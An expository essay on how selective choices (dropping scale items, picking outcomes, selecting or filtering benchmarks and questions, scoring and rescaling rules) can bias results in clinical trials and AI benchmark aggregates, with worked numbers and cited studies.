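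Dropping items also biases the result when the treatment works. If the treatment shifts all five items equally and a composite of three items chosen in advance would have an expected z of 1.5, choosing the three most favourable items after seeing the data raises this to about 2.5 when the items are uncorrelated. If the treatment helps with only some items, the selected composite partly reflects a real effect, but on something narrower than the construct the scale is named for.

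### Deleting by alpha and testing after each deletion

An analyst who chooses every deletion by Cronbach's alpha can still inflate the false-positive rate by testing the result after each one. Stefan and Schönbrodt simulated this practice, which they call scale redefinition. A simulated researcher regresses one variable on the average of a scale that is unrelated to it. If the result is not significant, the researcher deletes the item whose removal gives the highest alpha, then tests both the shortened scale and the deleted item by itself. The deleted item is included because it is easy to argue afterwards that a badly fitting item measured something different. The researcher repeats these steps until a result is significant or the number of deletions reaches a limit.

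They varied the following conditions, with 30,000 simulated datasets for each combination:

- 5 or 10 items in the original scale;
- correlations of 0.3 or 0.7 between the items;
- up to 1, 3 or 7 deletions;
- samples of 30, 50, 100 or 300 people.

False-positive rates rose sharply as the researcher deleted more items, and they were higher when the items were weakly correlated. Scale length mattered only because longer scales allow more deletions.

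The scale was the predictor in these simulations, whereas a trial uses it as the outcome. This makes little difference, because swapping the two in a regression with a single predictor leaves the p-value unchanged. The usual comparison of two group means is a regression of this kind.

Deleting one, three or seven items allows up to 3, 7 or 15 tests. If the tests were independent, the false-positive rates would be 14%, 30% and 54%, but the actual rates are lower because the tests overlap. If one item is deleted from a five-item scale and the test statistics are assumed to be jointly normal, the rate is about 10% when the items correlate at 0.3 and 8% when they correlate at 0.7. At a correlation of 0.3, it would be only about 6% if the deleted item were not also tested on its own. So most of the extra risk at this stage comes from treating the discarded item as a new measure.

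In LMU Munich's *Gazing into the Abyss of p-Hacking*, an interactive version of the simulations, the simulated researcher also tests a score made from all the deleted items. Stefan and Schönbrodt cite an earlier simulation by Ingre that combined alternative versions of two scales with five regression models, in which false positives reached 97%. Few researchers would try that many combinations by hand, so the figure is a better guide to how high the rate can go with these choices than to the rate in ordinary studies.

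A deletion rule protects the result only if the researcher sets both the criterion and the stopping point in advance. Deleting items until alpha stops rising and then testing once is close to safe, but deleting the worst item and checking whether the result improves is not, even if alpha always determines which item is deleted.

### What an unreported deletion hides

Dropping an item has the same effect on the estimate whether or not the paper reports it, but readers can't correct for a deletion they don't know about. Suppose a paper reports a three-item scale with z = 2.1 (p = 0.036). If the three items were the best of five uncorrelated ones, chance would produce a z at least that high about 9% of the time, compared with 1.8% for a scale fixed in advance. A reader who knows about the two dropped items can ask for the five-item result. Readers of the arm-circumference study could do this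 because its researchers disclosed their deletions.

Surveys and audits suggest that researchers often leave out whole outcomes. In a survey cited by Stefan and Schönbrodt, more than 60% of respondents admitted to reporting outcome measures selectively. They also cite a review of Danish randomized trials in which 50% of efficacy outcomes and 65% of harm outcomes per trial were incompletely reported. Dropped items are probably harder to detect than dropped outcomes, because the paper still reports a result under the scale's name.

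Researchers can look for this problem by comparing scales that anyone can check with scales that only the researchers who used them have seen. Marshall, Lockwood and colleagues (2000) did this for schizophrenia treatments in *Unpublished rating scales*. They randomly drew 300 trials, half of drugs and half of other treatments, from a register of about 4,000. Of these, 149 were eligible and reported data from rating scales, giving 456 comparisons between treatment and control groups. One rater determined whether each scale had been published without knowing the results, and another recorded the results without knowing which scales had been published.

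They used two definitions of a superior treatment. The looser one accepted any significant difference that the trial's researchers claimed, even on a single item or at an interim point. The stricter one required a significant difference on the overall score at the end of the trial.

| Trials and definition | Superior on unpublished scales | Superior on published scales | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
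| All trials, looser | 74 of 133 (56%) | 131 of 323 (41%) | 1.37 |
| All trials, stricter | 40 of 133 (30%) | 50 of 323 (15%) | 1.94 |
| Drug trials, stricter | 18 of 59 (31%) | 33 of 173 (19%) | 1.60 |
| Non-drug trials, stricter | 22 of 74 (30%) | 17 of 150 (11%) | 2.62 |

On the stricter definition, comparisons using unpublished scales were nearly twice as likely to favour the treatment, with a 95% interval for the relative risk of 1.35 to 2.79. Marshall and colleagues estimated that about a third of the strict claims of superiority in non-drug trials would have disappeared if the researchers had used published scales.

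The study cannot show that anyone dropped items. Marshall and colleagues suggest that researchers may have removed unfavourable items from scales they owned, which would be riskier with a published scale. But researchers may also have been more likely to leave out non-significant results from unpublished scales. Small or low-quality trials may have used unpublished scales more often, although the association remained in trials where raters did not know which treatment patients had received (relative risk 1.81).

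The association was stronger in non-drug trials, where unpublished scales tended to have many items, than in drug trials, where they often had only one item and so had none that could be dropped. This fits the item-dropping explanation, but the evidence is indirect because the two kinds of trial differ in many other ways. The confidence intervals are also probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if all 456 comparisons were independent, even though they come from 149 trials.

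### One aggression task, thirteen scores

Researchers can change a composite by choosing which responses to count, even if they keep every question. For example, in the Competitive Reaction Time Task, a laboratory measure of aggression, participants believe they are playing against another person. The winner of each round can punish the loser with a blast of noise, and participants set its volume, its duration or both. The standard version has 25 rounds, and the settings in each round are effectively the items.

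Published studies have scored the task in many ways. Some use only the first of the 25 rounds. Others average the rounds after a loss, multiply volume by duration, or count how often a participant chose a volume of 8 or more out of 10. In *Press CRTT to measure aggressive behavior*, Elson, Mohseni and colleagues (2014) found at least 13 versions of the score and applied them to three of their own experiments on video games. The table gives p-values for the effect of violent content in two of these experiments, using five of the 13 scores.

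| Score | Study 1 (214 people) | Study 2 (84 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Volume in the first round | 0.070 | 0.779 |
| Average volume | 0.269 | 0.074 |
| Average volume after a loss | 0.303 | 0.045 |
| Average of volume × duration | 0.429 | 0.099 |
| Number of high-volume settings | 0.719 | < 0.001 |

No score gave the strongest result in all three experiments. First-round volume came closest to significance in Study 1 but showed no sign of an effect in Study 2, and the count of high volumes did the reverse. In the third experiment, which compared losing a football game with winning it, participants could set only the duration, so six of the scores applied. Only first-round duration was significant (p = 0.043), but its p-value in Study 2 was 0.959. If one score were a more sensitive measure of aggression, it should have stood out more consistently, although the experiments differed in their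 games and procedures.

In Study 2, players of the violent game chose both high volumes and low volumes (1 to 3) more often (p = 0.002 for low volumes), and the two effects largely cancelled out in the average. Elson and colleagues point out that a researcher could use these data to claim that violent games increase aggression, reduce it or have no effect. The claim of a reduction needs a count of low volumes, which was not among the 13 published scores. The result for high volumes is too strong to dismiss as the best of 13 attempts, since its p-value stays below 0.05 when multiplied by 13. The violent game may really have pushed people towards both extremes, which neither count shows alone.

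The choice of score may matter less when researchers use the task to study personality traits. *Analytic flexibility in laboratory aggression paradigms*, which cites a review that found more than 150 scoring strategies, reports that the task's correlations with these traits vary only slightly between scores. Treatment effects could still vary between scores, particularly in experiments with about 80 participants.

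### Opposite conclusions from one village programme

A trial in Sierra Leone shows how far selection can go when a construct is broad and researchers have measured it in many ways. In *Reshaping Institutions*, Casey, Glennerster and Miguel (2012) evaluated GoBifo, a programme that gave villages grants and required women and young adults to take part in running local projects. They randomly assigned the programme within a sample of 236 villages. One question was whether it had a lasting effect on local institutions, which they measured through collective action, trust, participation and political attitudes.

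In 2005, before the programme began, the researchers agreed on the main hypotheses with its staff. In 2009, before analysing the follow-up data, they archived a plan that listed the exact outcomes. The main result for institutions averaged all the planned outcomes, each in standard deviation units, so they could not drop an item for being unfavourable. The effect was 0.028 standard deviations (95% interval −0.012 to 0.068), a fairly precise estimate of little or no effect.

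Many individual outcomes were still significant. Seven of the 62 outcomes for the hypothesis on collective action showed significant effects, three positive and four negative. So did seven of the 82 for the hypothesis on the inclusion of marginalized groups, four positive and three negative. Casey and colleagues used selected outcomes to write two false accounts of their own trial.

In the negative account, GoBifo wore villagers out with meetings and weakened local institutions. The researchers had given each village a tarpaulin to see how villagers would decide to use it. In GoBifo villages, people were 11 percentage points less likely to report that everyone had an equal say in the decision, and the village was 12 points less likely to be able to show the tarpaulin for inspection. Turnout in local elections was 4 points lower.

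In the positive account, the programme spread democratic habits. GoBifo villages were 14 percentage points more likely to have taken minutes at their latest meeting and 25 points more likely to store building materials in a public place. Membership of women's groups was 6 points higher, and more people agreed that responsible young people could be good leaders.

The negative account uses six outcomes and the positive one uses seven. Either set would look like a reasonable index of institutional quality to a reader who did not know about the other outcomes. Three of the six negative effects and one of the seven positive effects are significant only at the 10% level. Even so, an index built from either set would pool estimates that all point the same way, so its overall p-value could look much more convincing than the p-values of the individual effects.

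BITSS's *A pre-analysis plan example* notes that a separate World Bank evaluation of GoBifo, which had no registered plan, found more positive effects. It is unclear whether selective reporting was the reason.

### Four outcomes in a chatbot trial

Researchers running trials of how AI affects people face the same choices, because wellbeing is as broad a construct as institutional quality. In 2025, OpenAI and MIT reported a four-week randomized trial of ChatGPT use that compared text with two styles of voice chat, and personal conversations with other kinds. According to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the researchers registered their questions and hypotheses in advance. The questions named four separate outcomes: loneliness, socializing with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

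For at least three of these, the researchers used published questionnaires instead of deriving a scale from the trial's own data. They measured loneliness with the eight-item ULS-8 and dependence with the nine-item ADS-9. Readers can therefore check the reported items against a fixed list, which Marshall and colleagues found missing in many schizophrenia trials. But researchers can still reword, drop or rescore items in a published scale.

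If someone combined the outcomes in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) into one score, the result would depend on which outcomes they included. The paper reports regression coefficients for the end of the trial, adjusted for participants' starting levels. Loneliness fell slightly (−0.02), but so did socializing (−0.02), while dependence (0.10) and problematic use (0.04) rose. All four p-values were below 0.0001.

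Suppose an analyst reversed the signs where necessary, so that higher always meant better, and averaged the coefficients. The average would be −0.035 with all four outcomes, zero with only loneliness and socializing, and +0.02 with loneliness alone. These averages are only illustrative because the questionnaires use different response scales. But an analyst could call any of the three "wellbeing" and so report harm, no change, or benefit. The researchers avoided this by reporting the outcomes separately. The overall changes are weak evidence about chatbots because every participant used one, and the holidays or the season could also have affected loneliness and socializing.

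### Bad items and fresh samples

There are good reasons to remove some items. If respondents misread a question, or almost all of them give the same answer, the item adds noise that hides a real effect. The problem is real even if the analyst notices it only after collecting the data, and keeping the item just because it was in the original plan would make the measurement worse.

Removing a bad item usually increases the measured effect only modestly, though. Suppose four good items correlate at 0.4, a fifth is pure noise, and a treatment improves the construct by half a standard deviation. The measured effect is 0.40 standard deviations with all five items and 0.43 with the four good ones. Removing the noise item increases statistical power about as much as recruiting 11% more participants. Even if respondents read the fifth item backwards, so that it correlates at −0.4 with the others,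 removing it raises the effect only from 0.37 to 0.43.

The size of the change in the result gives a rough check on the argument. Removing one bad item from five can make a nearly significant result significant, but it should not turn a clear null result into a large effect. In a trial with 50 people per group and no true effect, choosing the best three of five uncorrelated items produces an apparent effect of 0.19 standard deviations. When a few deletions change the result that much, selection is a more likely explanation than noise.

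A better check is to choose the items in one sample and test them in another. In the worked example, the three chosen items have an expected composite z of 0.96 in the sample used to choose them but 0 in a new sample, because the chance differences that made them look good do not carry over. If the deleted items were bad, the shortened scale should keep its advantage in the new sample. Alpha also needs to be re-estimated there, because the alpha from the first sample is too high as well.

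Researchers who cannot recruit a new sample can split the one they have, selecting items on one half and testing on the other, but the estimate will be less precise. With 100 people per group, using half for selection raises the standard error of the final estimate from 0.14 to 0.20 standard deviations, and the smallest effect that the trial would detect 80% of the time rises from about 0.40 to 0.56. Researchers can recover some of the lost precision by swapping the halves, repeating the process, and averaging the two estimates. If the two rounds select different items, the selection was unstable, and the average mixes effects on two different scales.

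If a trial gives the same questionnaire before and after treatment, the researchers can also choose items from the first set of answers, before anyone has been treated, and then fix the list. The chatbot trial measured its outcomes at the start and again at week four, so it could have done this without extra participants. Analysts can use baseline answers to find items that people misread or that fit poorly with the rest, but not to pick the items that will respond to the treatment.

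## Choosing the benchmarks and test questions in an AI aggregate

The builder of a benchmark aggregate chooses which benchmarks to include, usually when many scores are already public. Each benchmark's developers chose its questions earlier, often after seeing how existing models answered them.

### Choosing the benchmarks

Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) showed early on, in *The Benchmark Lottery*, how much the choice of tasks can affect a ranking. They took the results of 55 models on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks with an overall score that averages all eight, and ranked the models again by their average scores on different combinations of tasks. The 70 possible combinations of four tasks produced six different winners. For the top three or top five places, almost 60 of the 70 rankings disagreed with one another.

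The six winners matter more than the 60 rankings. Most of the models were variants of the transformer, so many probably had very similar scores, and swapping second and third place is enough to create a new ranking. But someone promoting any of the six winning models could have picked four reasonable tasks on which it came first.

Dehghani and colleagues found something similar on Long Range Arena, a benchmark for models that process long inputs. The model with the highest average score did not come first on any of the five tasks they listed. Without ListOps, a task about nested operations on lists of numbers, it dropped to third, behind two models that had not been in the top three. A model can have the highest average by scoring consistently well across tasks, so it may suit someone who needs all five, but a user with one task in mind would choose another model.

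A set of tasks can also unintentionally favour one type of model. In GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, seven of the eight tasks involve judging how two or more pieces of text relate to each other. Dehghani and colleagues point out that this suits models that can compare the texts directly, and that other equally practical tasks might have encouraged different designs. In fields without a standard set of tests, such as recommender systems, researchers can choose tests that suit their own method.

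A simple check on a ranking is to leave out one benchmark at a time. Let d_j be model A's lead over model B on benchmark j, and let D be the sum of these leads. In a plain average, A ranks higher if D is positive, and dropping benchmark j then reverses the order exactly when d_j exceeds D. Suppose A leads by 0.5 points on average over ten benchmarks. Then D is 5, and removing any one benchmark on which A leads by more than 5 points puts B ahead.

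*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), which combines tests of how models affect people, reports whether one model's lead over another holds when a single component benchmark is left out. On the positive measures, a model called Terra had a small lead over one called Luna, but leaving out either of two benchmarks reversed their order. On the negative measures, Terra stayed ahead whichever benchmark was left out. Only the second lead is robust enough to support a claim that one model is better, and even that claim depends on which benchmarks were in the pool at the start.

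### Benchmarks that share a label

One way to limit the choice is to include benchmarks by topic, for example every test of reasoning. This works only if tests with the same label measure roughly the same thing. Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) checked this in *BenchBrowser*, using a search tool they built to find relevant questions across more than 20 benchmark suites. They ranked eight models on a benchmark designed for a particular use, then again on related questions from other benchmarks. They kept only the uses for which human annotators judged these questions at least partly relevant on average.

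They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. Small question sets give noisy rankings, so they also measured how well a similar-sized sample of the original benchmark reproduced the full benchmark's ranking. For some uses, the questions from elsewhere did nearly as well as this sample. For others they did much worse, and some rankings were inverted. In one case, the best models on a multiple-choice test about Hinduism were close to the worst on related questions from HellaSwag, which asks models to complete a passage.

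Diddee and colleagues trace the inversions to differences in format or scoring, interpretation of the skill, and whether questions require recall or application. Some of the matches were loose. For "solving puzzles", the tool paired a task about the colours of objects in a row with a request for help from someone new to crosswords. A careful analyst probably wouldn't combine these, so the most extreme inversions may overstate the risk for a well-built aggregate.

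Benchmarks that set the same tasks can also rank models differently. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compares two cybersecurity benchmarks that both ask models to score vulnerabilities and identify attackers. The tau between their rankings of the same ten models was only 0.29 for scoring vulnerabilities and 0.24 for identifying attackers. Without ties, a tau of 0.29 means that the benchmarks ordered 29 of the 45 pairs of models the same way and 16 the opposite way. The benchmarks differed in how they extracted answers, handled alternative names for attackers and awarded points. One principal component still explained 95% of the variance in the audit's table of scores, so a dominant component does not guarantee a stable ranking.

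A benchmark's answer format may affect its results more than the concept it is labeled as testing. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and examined which pairs of benchmarks ranked the models similarly. For tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, they predicted the correlation between two benchmarks from whether the pair shared a concept or a format. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they divided formats only into tests graded by a language model and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared. An analyst who builds a "reasoning" score from multiple-choice tests is therefore also favoring models that are good at multiple choice.

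The questions under one label can also cover a subject unevenly. When Diddee and colleagues searched for questions about writing a function, 87% of the results for Python were relevant, compared with 10% for Go, another programming language. A good "coding" score may therefore be weak evidence of ability in Go.

On LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), the site's visitors determine the mix of prompts. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analysed 135,634 votes from 2025 and found that about 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software development. Model rankings varied with the type of prompt. More than 1,000 prompts were simple greetings, for which users still picked a winner 79% of the time, and 205 asked how many times the letter "r" appears in "strawberry". These two groups make up less than 1% of the votes, so the large share of programming prompts probably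 affects the overall ranking much more.

### Keeping the questions that models fail

Benchmark developers often use model results to choose individual questions. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of expert academic knowledge, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) rejected questions that several leading models could already answer. They logged more than 70,000 attempts, sent about 13,000 questions to human reviewers and ended with 2,500. Filtering questions this way leaves room for improvement. Leading models already scored above 90% on MMLU, whereas GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the new test and o1 scored 8.0%. Phan and colleagues say the low scores are partly by design, and warn that small gains near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

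Filtering can penalize the models used as filters. Suppose models A and B each answer 600 of 1,000 candidate questions correctly, including 450 that both get right. If the developer removes every question that A answered correctly, 400 remain. A scores 0% on these, while B answers 150 correctly and scores 37.5%, although the two models did equally well on the full pool. In practice, the penalty is smaller because a filter model may fail a question during selection and get it right later, which is one reason for the non-zero scores on Humanity's Last Exam. Using several filter models spreads the penalty among them but still favours models that were not used as filters.

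Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this effect with 18 models and four language datasets. They used each model in turn to filter the questions, removing those that simple classifiers could answer from the model's internal representations. Filtering with a stronger model made the tests harder for nearly every model. On one dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. A model that shared its pretrained base with the filter usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose.

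These were older and smaller models, and the algorithm differs from asking experts to write questions that a chatbot gets wrong. Phang and colleagues also looked at ANLI, a dataset of questions that people wrote to make certain models fail, which is closer to how Humanity's Last Exam works. RoBERTa-Large, the target in the second and third rounds, scored well below chance, while most other models scored around chance. The evidence from written questions covers only a few target models, but it also suggests that choosing questions a model gets wrong lowers that model's score more than the scores of others.

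Filtering out questions that models answer correctly also increases the share of faulty questions. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and models solve 80% of the sound questions but never give the wrong official answer on the faulty ones. After filtering, the sound questions left make up 19% of the original pool and the faulty ones 5%, so about 21% of the remaining questions are faulty. Phang and colleagues found a related pattern, in which stronger filters left more questions on which human annotators had disagreed. Expert review can remove many of the faulty questions, but a much larger share of the questions reviewed will be faulty than in the original pool.

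To estimate the penalty, developers could filter with some of the models and keep the rest for testing. If a filter model and a held-out model scored equally on the unfiltered pool, a large gap between them on the final test would be a sign of bias. This requires developers to keep the rejected questions and, ideally, to repeat the comparison with several pairs. Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the filter models to judge how difficult the test is.

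### Removing flawed questions after scores exist

There is a strong case for correcting a published test, because models lose points for correct responses when the official answers are wrong. Humanity's Last Exam needed corrections. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 closely reviewed physics questions had incorrect or physically impossible official answers. Even a low error rate can matter when scores are close. Dehghani and colleagues cite an audit of ten popular test sets, including one with 6% of its labels wrong, in which fixing the errors changed the order of models with similar scores.

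Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked all 2,500 questions in two stages:

1. Outside experts assessed each question and answer, several leading models each made repeated attempts, and internal experts made the final decision. They approved 668 questions unchanged.
2. Two independent teams proposed repairs to questions that seemed fixable, and internal experts chose or combined the proposals. This produced 1,143 revised questions.

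The remaining 689 questions stayed in the release, marked as uncertain. The repairs also covered unclear questions and faulty worked solutions, so the number of revisions does not mean that almost half of the official answers were wrong. Across eight models, accuracy rose by an average of 7 to 10 percentage points, and by 30 to 40 points on questions with a faulty statement or answer.

A higher average does not show whether the correction was fair. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, whose Qwen team develops models that compete on this test. Using models to find errors can also introduce bias, because a wrong official answer stands out when a model gives the right one but not when the model makes the same mistake. Corrections may therefore help the models used for checking more than others, even if every correction is accurate. Zhai and colleagues reduced this risk by having experts examine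 every question and treating model answers only as supporting evidence.

If a fraction f of the questions are faulty and every model scores zero on them, removing them divides every score by 1 − f and cannot change the ranking. With 5% removed, for example, scores of 60% and 55% become 63.2% and 57.9%. If two models do switch places, they must have performed differently on the removed questions, which are then worth checking for bias. For repaired questions, the equivalent test is to compare the gains of models that helped to find errors with those of held-out models that had similar original scores. With HLE-Verified, it would also make sense to compare Qwen's gains with those of other developers' models.

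Removing questions can also change what a test covers. Zhai and colleagues repaired questions only in mathematics, the natural sciences, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can check answers more objectively. A score based only on the 1,811 approved and revised questions would probably give less weight to the humanities than the original test did.

### Dropping saturated tests

A test is saturated when the best models score so highly that it no longer separates them. Keeping a saturated test in the aggregate can add noise, especially after standardization. For example, if models score around 98% on a 500-question test, sampling error alone has a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. When all the scores lie between 97% and 99%, much of the variation is chance, but standardization gives it the same influence as a real spread from 40% to 80% on another test.

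Desai and colleagues used an explicit rule to exclude benchmarks. They measured the gap between the best and median models, rescaled it, and excluded any benchmark where the result was below 0.05. This removed four of the 56 benchmarks. They excluded four more because formatting problems made the rankings unreliable, which left 48. Another analyst can repeat these exclusions, which would not be possible if they had written only that they "left out tests that are no longer informative."

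The rule still depends on which models the analyst includes. If six models score 98, 97, 97, 96, 60 and 40, the gap between the best and the median is only 1.5 points, so the test looks saturated even though it separates the two weakest models from the rest. Dropping it helps those two. More generally, dropping easy tests favours models that do well on hard problems but make basic mistakes. If the aggregate supports a safety decision, the analyst has good reason to keep such a test as a separate pass-or-fail requirement, because a future model could fail it.

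An analyst can test a saturation rule by applying it to older models, then checking whether the excluded benchmarks also fail to separate newer ones. Desai and colleagues similarly split their models by release date to test their main findings, which held both for 27 models released before October 2024 and for 26 released afterwards. The analyst can also try the rule on weaker models, because a benchmark that fails to separate the leading models may still separate small, cheap ones.

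### Choosing a small subset of questions

Running every question on every model is expensive, so researchers look for small subsets that give nearly the same result. *Benchmark^2* (2026) describes a method that keeps 35% of the questions. It selected the questions using only models trained to follow instructions, then tested them on base models, which have not had that training. The average tau between rankings from the full and shortened question sets was 0.93, so about 96 or 97 of every 100 pairs of models stayed in the same order.

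This is good evidence that the shortened tests preserve rankings, but it would be more convincing if they were also compared with random subsets of the same size. For a model that scores 60% on 1,000 questions, a random 350 would typically give a score within about two points of that, so random selection would also preserve many rankings. Testing on entirely new model families would help too, because a base model and its instruction-trained version share most of their training. A subset may also work less well for later models with different weaknesses, so it needs checking again as models change.

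Larger models within each family scored higher on the selected questions than on the full benchmarks. *Benchmark^2* treats this as a sign that the selected questions identify capable models better. But favoring questions on which larger models do well would produce the same gain, even if the rejected questions measured something important.

*STEM* (2025) makes a similar preference explicit in the way it weights whole benchmarks. It bases each weight on

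D_j = σ_j × ρ_j

where σ_j is the standard deviation of the models' scores on benchmark j and ρ_j is the correlation between those scores and the logarithm of model size. With a standard deviation of 10 points, a benchmark gets a value of 9 if its correlation with size is 0.9, but only 1 if the correlation is 0.1. This reduces the influence of noisy tests, but also of tests on which small models do as well as large ones. Kearns tried to remove the effect of size from benchmark scores, whereas this formula builds it in. Nobody could use the resulting score to show that larger models are more capable, because the weights already assume it.

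Analysts also drop whole benchmarks that correlate strongly with others and so seem redundant. This is risky when the correlation is based on few models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for AI agents, reports that one measure had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU across the first nine models but only 0.16 across 20. An analyst who dropped the measure after nine models would have lost information that MMLU does not provide.

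### When curation is not arbitrary

Using every available test and question isn't neutral, because it gives more weight to topics with many benchmarks, counts near-duplicates more than once and treats wrong official answers as correct. Researchers therefore have to decide what to keep, and their decision can be sound even if they make it after the scores are known.

Decisions are easiest to defend when they rest on evidence that would be the same whichever model was winning. A mathematical proof that an official answer is wrong is evidence of this kind. Zhu's coverage rules also qualify because they depended on how many scores were available, not how high they were. Saturation and redundancy are harder to defend as reasons for exclusion because they depend on model results, so analysts need to fix the cut-off and the set of models before they see how the ranking changes. Reviewers should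 check the questions models answered correctly in the same way as those they failed, preferably without knowing which models would benefit.

Developers can let others check their decisions by publishing the removed items, the reason for each removal, and every model's score before and after. Zhai and colleagues released the uncertain questions along with the source of the doubt and the expertise needed to resolve it, so other researchers can disagree with individual decisions and recalculate the scores. But public test questions can leak into training data, so developers of private benchmarks may prefer to give the removed questions to an independent auditor and publish only the reasons and the scores.

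## Scoring, rescaling and weighting the parts

Once the benchmarks and questions are fixed, the analyst still has to score each answer, put the scores on a common scale and combine them. The choice made at any of these steps can change how the models rank, even if their answers stay the same.

### Turning answers into scores

In February 2025, new scoring software changed the rankings on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which included MATH-Hard, a set of 1,324 difficult mathematics problems. The old evaluator searched for a fixed closing sentence, converted the answer in it to a symbolic expression and compared that with the official answer. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes failures at all three steps. The evaluator missed correct answers when a model worded the closing sentence differently, misread intervals and matrices, and treated 1/3 and 0.333333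 as different numbers.

Hugging Face replaced the evaluator and re-evaluated all 3,751 models. On average, models were credited with 61 more problems, a gain of 4.66 percentage points, but the gains were very uneven. Scores more than doubled for Qwen models and almost tripled for DeepSeek models, which usually put their answers in a box that the old evaluator could not read. These uneven gains substantially changed the top 20 on MATH-Hard. On the overall leaderboard, which averaged six benchmarks, the top four kept their places, but many other models rose by 200 places or more.

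Whether the old scores were wrong depends on what the mathematics test was meant to measure. Following a required format is a useful skill, but the leaderboard already tested instruction following separately, so marking down correct mathematics for its format counted that skill twice. Hugging Face first noticed the problem because Qwen's scores looked too low, so its decision to investigate depended on the results. It then applied the new evaluator to every model, which limited the bias this could cause.

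*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, the audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks, includes cases in which only the scoring rule changed. One benchmark reports several metrics without naming a main one. On the same outputs, the model Primus-Merged scored 0.3% when answers had to match exactly and 80.0% when only the beginning had to match. Another benchmark left unreadable answers out of the denominator. Gemma-4 gave readable answers to two of 1,000 questions, both correct, so it scored 100% on readable answers but 0.2% on all questions.

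How a test elicits an answer can also reverse a ranking. A multiple-choice test can extract the chosen letter from the model's written response or compare the probabilities the model assigns to the options. On one benchmark, Qwen3.6 led Gemma-4 85.9% to 45.7% when scored on written responses, but Gemma-4 led 86.6% to 59.2% when scored on probabilities.

These are extreme cases. Among the affected models, the median gap was 1.3 points between ways of extracting answers and 2.8 points between scoring written responses and scoring probabilities. Most models therefore lose little, but a few lose almost all of their score, which is enough to distort a ranking.

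The audit also re-ran the benchmarks with standardized prompts, generation settings and scoring. Nine of the ten models moved by at least three ranks on at least one benchmark. These changes overstate the effect of scoring alone, because the models produced new answers. The standardized version also uses a language model as judge, which is another choice. The audit presents this version as a diagnostic tool that others need not treat as correct.

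### Rescaling and aggregation rules

Analysts can rescale the item scores before combining them, or use only the order of the models on each test. The main methods are:

| Method | Calculation | Can adding a model change the order of two others? |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max rescaling, then a mean | (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest) | Yes, if it changes the lowest or highest score |
| Z-scores, then a mean | (score − mean) / standard deviation | Yes |
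| Arithmetic mean of raw scores | Sum of J scores, divided by J | No |
| Geometric mean of raw scores | J-th root of the product of J scores | No |
| Mean win rate | Share of other models beaten on each test, averaged over tests | Yes |
| Borda count | With n models, n − 1 points for first place on a test, down to 0 for last, then summed | Yes |
| Factor-score weights | More weight for items that reflect the factor more clearly | Yes, if the analyst re-estimates the weights |

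Without ties, the Borda count and the mean win rate give the same ranking, because a model's Borda points on a test equal the number of models it beats there.

Suppose model X scores 90, 40 and 50 on three tests, model Y scores 60, 50 and 62, and model Z comes last on every test. The table compares X and Y under several methods. For methods where Z's scores affect the comparison, it shows results with two different sets of scores for Z.

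| Method | X | Y | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 60.0 | 57.3 | X |
| Geometric mean | 56.5 | 57.1 | Y |
| Tests won | 1 | 2 | Y |
| Min-max, Z at 20, 38, 48 | 0.44 | 0.86 | Y |
| Min-max, Z at 58, 0, 0 | 0.87 | 0.69 | X |
| Z-scores, Z at 20, 38, 48 | 0.04 | 0.97 | Y |
| Z-scores, Z at 58, 0, 0 | 0.78 | 0.40 | X |

X has one very high score, which raises its arithmetic mean. The geometric mean depends on ratios, so it favors Y's more even results. But the order it gives also depends on whether the analyst counts successes or failures. The error rates are 10, 60 and 50 for X and 40, 50 and 38 for Y, with geometric means of 31.1 and 42.4. Lower is better for errors, so X now leads, although the data and the rule are the same. The arithmetic mean gives the same order either way.

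Under min-max rescaling, Z's scores determine the result because they set the bottom of each scale. With Z at 20, 38 and 48, the three tests have ranges of 70, 12 and 14 points. Dividing by the range makes a point on the second test count almost six times as much as a point on the first, which favours Y. With Z at 58, 0 and 0, the ranges are 32, 50 and 62, so a point counts most on the first test, where X is far ahead. An analyst's decision whether to include an obviously weak model may therefore determine which model wins.

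Fixed endpoints prevent this. Xu, Mai and Liang (2025) combined five tests in *HELM Capabilities*, four of which already ran from 0 to 1. The fifth, a dialogue test called WildBench, is scored from 1 to 10, so they mapped 1 to 0 and 10 to 1, regardless of the scores the models achieved. Researchers running a trial can do something similar by dividing each item by the control group's standard deviation, so that the treatment cannot affect the scale.

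### Why equal weights do not give equal influence

An average with equal weights seems neutral, but a test on which the models differ widely has more effect on the ranking than one on which they score about the same. Suppose two tests are uncorrelated across models, with standard deviations of 20 and 5 points. The variance of their sum is 20² + 5² = 425, and the first test supplies 400 of that, or 94%. More generally, item j's share of the variance of a composite S is

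share_j = w_j Cov(z_j, S) / Var(S)

The items' shares of the composite's variance add up to one. Each share depends on the item's weight, its spread and its correlations with the other items. Standardizing makes the spreads equal but leaves the correlations unchanged, so near-duplicate benchmarks still pull the composite towards whatever they have in common.

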